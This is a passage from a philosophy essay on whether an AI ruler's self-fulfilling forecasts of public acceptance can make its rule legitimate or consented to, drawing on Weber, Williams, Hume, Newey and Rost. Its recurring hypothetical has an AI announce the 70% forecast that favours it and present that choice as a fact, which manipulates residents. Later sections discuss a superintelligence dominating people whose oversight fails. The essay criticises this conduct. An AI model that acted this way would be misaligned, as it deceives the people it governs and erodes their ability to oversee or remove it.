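In *Can power be self‐legitimating?*, Cozzaglio and Greene (2019) defend Weber. They agree that power can't legitimate itself, but they think Weber's view already allows for this, because a ruler must uphold the values that its claim to legitimacy relies on. Suppose the AI claims to serve a people who value honest majority decisions. If it then announces 70% instead of 30% because 70% suits it, it betrays those values, even if nobody finds out. On this reading, an AI could fail Weber's standard too, but because it betrayed the values it claimed to uphold, not because it produced its own support.

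According to Rossi, Cozzaglio and Greene consider three ways in which Williams could defend the stricter principle:

- Williams could say that it is wrong to use power to influence people's beliefs. That is a moral claim, which a realist can't start from.
- Williams could say that a power that produces its own acceptance has no truly political relationship with its subjects. That assumes the very account of politics that is in dispute.
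- Williams could say that such a power hasn't secured order, safety and trust, which Williams called the first political question. That is very hard to show, because a state can keep order while shaping what people believe.

Rossi gives up the first two and defends the third. If a ruler has distorted people's understanding of their society, they can't properly judge whether it has secured these things. Rossi's example is apartheid South Africa, where official stories about ethnic origins may have helped disguise a kind of internal warfare as ordinary government.

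People who aren't realists can take the first option and say that an AI wrongs people by manipulating them, without showing that this follows from the nature of politics. Cozzaglio and Greene's argument is therefore a bigger problem for Williams's method than for the principle.

Newey doubts that any test can settle such cases. He describes a "power loop", in which an authority's attempt to justify itself to its subjects is itself an example of its power over them, and so raises the question it was supposed to settle. An AI is in a power loop if it governs a city and tells residents that most of them accept its rule. The justification may still succeed, but Newey thinks people tend to judge it by their existing political views. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, for example, it was itself a political question whether nationalists were at war with the British state or were a political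 minority within it.

In the city, the AI's supporters might count the 70% acceptance as consent, and its opponents might say that the AI had manufactured it. Newey is probably right that no principle would end that argument, but the auditor's figures could narrow it. Both sides would have to admit that 40%, less than a majority, would have accepted the AI without the forecast.

### Accepting because others will

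The philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that government rests only on opinion. He reasoned that a tyrant can control few people by his own strength, and that the rest of his power depends on what each of us thinks or on "the presumed opinion of others". If Hume was right, every ruler benefits from people's expectations about one another, and an AI that forecasts acceptance only states such an expectation openly.

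Many useful institutions work like this. People take banknotes because they expect shops to take them, and a constitution lasts partly because officials expect one another to follow it. Learning this gives nobody a reason to refuse banknotes, so these institutions can pass Williams's test.

In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. A forecast that everyone would drive on the right from the Sunday of the switch gave each driver an excellent reason to do so, and it wronged nobody. But about 83% of voters had chosen to keep driving on the left in an advisory referendum in 1955, and the fact that they drove on the right after the switch didn't show that they had changed their minds.

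A forecast can also help people who agree with each other without knowing it. Suppose that 60% of another city already want the AI to govern, but most of them keep quiet because they think hardly anyone else agrees. A forecast of 60% would let them say so, revealing support that already existed. The AI's opponents might be disappointed, but the forecast wouldn't have wronged them.

The crowd-following city is different because either of two forecasts would come true there if the AI announced it. By announcing 70%, the AI chose between them and presented its choice as a finding. The undecided thought they were learning a fact about their fellow citizens, but that fact depended on what the AI announced. The 30% who never accept have a stronger complaint, because if the AI had announced 30%, they would have been part of a 70% majority against it. Drivers care less about which side of the road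 they use than about everyone using the same one, but it matters a great deal to the AI's opponents whether it rules them. The AI can't answer their complaint by pointing out that its forecast was accurate, because the other forecast would have been just as accurate.

The AI could answer most of this complaint by publishing both figures and explaining that the result depends on what people expect. People would then know they had a decision to make, and could make it by a method the AI didn't control, such as a secret ballot.

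### Asking instead of predicting

Even acceptance that passes Williams's test isn't yet consent. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, if the patient is awake and able to answer. If the surgeon operates without asking and the patient later says they would have agreed, the prediction was right but the patient never consented. Asking would have let the patient set conditions or refuse, as one in a hundred would.

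The same applies to an AI that can predict everyone's answer. Newey argues similarly that if someone objects to being coerced now, it is no answer to say that they agreed to it in some possible world. A prediction may be better evidence than a thought experiment, but it is still evidence about an agreement that nobody has made.

A forecast that 70% of people will consent implies that 30% won't. Even if all of the 70% consent, they give the AI authority only over themselves. Democracies also govern people who voted against the government, but this needs a further justification, such as a fair vote that the losers could have won and may win next time.

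*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied losers' consent, political scientists' term for the willingness of people who don't get the result they want to accept it as legitimate. A language model read interviews with participants and predicted how far each would support policies such as a higher minimum wage. An interactive display then showed the predictions beside recordings of people describing their experiences. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

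The display combined predictions with people's own voices, which may have mattered more, so the result doesn't show that the predictions made the difference. But if legitimacy is only a belief, as on Weber's view, a ruler could increase its legitimacy by improving its display. An AI ruler could also copy two features of the design. Participants voted before they saw the predictions, and they could dispute the system's prediction of their own views. A forecast of consent could likewise be a guess that each person is free to overrule.

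Asking people for their consent isn't enough if they can't refuse. In 1748 Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He gave the example of a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume thought that a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on small wages was no freer to leave his country. If an AI governed every country, even people who had money and spoke several languages couldn't escape its rule by moving.

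The man on the ship also didn't know he was boarding. People in the crowd-following city may not know that their own reaction helps to create the majority that persuades them. They should know what powers they are giving the AI and whether they can take them back. If the forecast helps persuade them, they should also know that it can affect the result. They don't need to understand everything about the AI, just as patients can agree to an operation without understanding the biochemistry.

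A person can consent to something because others accept it. Someone may join a trade union because most of their colleagues have joined, knowing what membership involves and that they could say no. Similarly, some of the 30% whom the forecast persuaded might go on to give real consent. The 30% who always accept haven't consented merely by liking the AI.

Rost argues that consent and other sources of legitimacy become much harder to secure if the ruler is far more capable than the people it rules. Existing theories assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. On Rawls's theory, citizens must be able to follow the reasons for using political power, and a superintelligence's reasoning could be too opaque for that. Jürgen Habermas requires laws to come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and a superintelligence might not be a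 member of the community holding the discussion.

Joseph Raz's theory seems more promising for an AI. On his theory, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand how the authority thinks, but they must be able to assess its record independently. A long record of correct forecasts of consent would be the wrong kind, because the AI might have made the forecasts come true. A fall in hospital deaths, counted by someone other than the AI, would be more relevant.

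Rost assesses a superintelligence with limited powers of government on six dimensions and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, which concern how far the AI's powers extend and how well the arrangement survives stress. The other two, which would need new political theory, are that people can't follow the AI's reasoning and that it dominates them. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being able to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives, whether or not one ever does. A kind AI that nobody could stop would therefore still dominate people, even if they had all once agreed to its rule.

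Rost also finds that the safeguards weaken together, because each depends on people's ability to oversee the AI. People who can't tell that the AI chose its forecasts to win support can't hold it to account for doing so, and may see no reason to replace it. This argument is about a superintelligence, and people might understand and control a less capable AI well enough to give real consent to its rule.

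Some of the researchers Rost cites set a stricter standard for the technology itself, arguing that nobody may develop a superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole. If ruling requires at least that much consent, an AI would lack permission to rule even if its forecast of 99% acceptance were perfectly accurate.

### Which causes of acceptance count?

People may come to accept an AI ruler for several reasons, and the three standards treat those reasons differently.

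| Why a person accepts the AI | Legitimacy for Weber? | Does it count for Williams? | Is it consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: they learn something true about the AI or about other people's views | Yes, if they think its rule rightful | Yes, if they can check it without relying on the AI | Only if they then agree and could have refused |
| Coordination: they want whatever most people will accept | Yes, if they also think its rule rightful | Yes, if the reason survives learning how the majority arose | Only if they know what they are agreeing to and could have refused |
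| Rationalisation: they talk themselves into liking what they can't change | Yes, if they think its rule rightful | No, if the takeover is the only reason | No, while they can't refuse |
| Lack of alternatives: they put up with the AI because they have no other option | No | No | No |

Coordination is harder to classify under Weber's account than the table suggests. Someone who accepts the AI only to stay out of trouble is calculating their own advantage, which Weber excludes, but someone who thinks majority support gives a ruler the right to rule holds the belief Weber had in mind. Both might give the same answer in a survey.

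The standards differ most over rationalisation, which psychologists have observed after real changes of policy and government. If support for the AI rises in the week after it takes over, the new supporters count under Weber's view as soon as they believe in its right to rule, while Williams's principle excludes those who came round only because it had taken over. But some people may have come round because they learned that the AI was less harsh than they had feared, which isn't rationalisation. An interviewer could try to separate the two groups by explaining how rationalisation works and asking people again, though people are not very reliable judges of what caused their own opinions.

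People's reasons for accepting the AI can also change over time. Suppose that after ten years the AI holds a free and secret vote, with real power to remove it, and 70% vote to keep it. Many of them may have come to like it only because they were once stuck with it, and Williams's principle would still discount their support if they had no other reason. The usual idea of consent is more lenient, since otherwise adults could hardly consent to anything their upbringing had taught them to want. The vote would be a good reason to let the AI keep governing, provided people had been free to hear its critics and could vote again later. It wouldn't mean they had consented to the first ten years.
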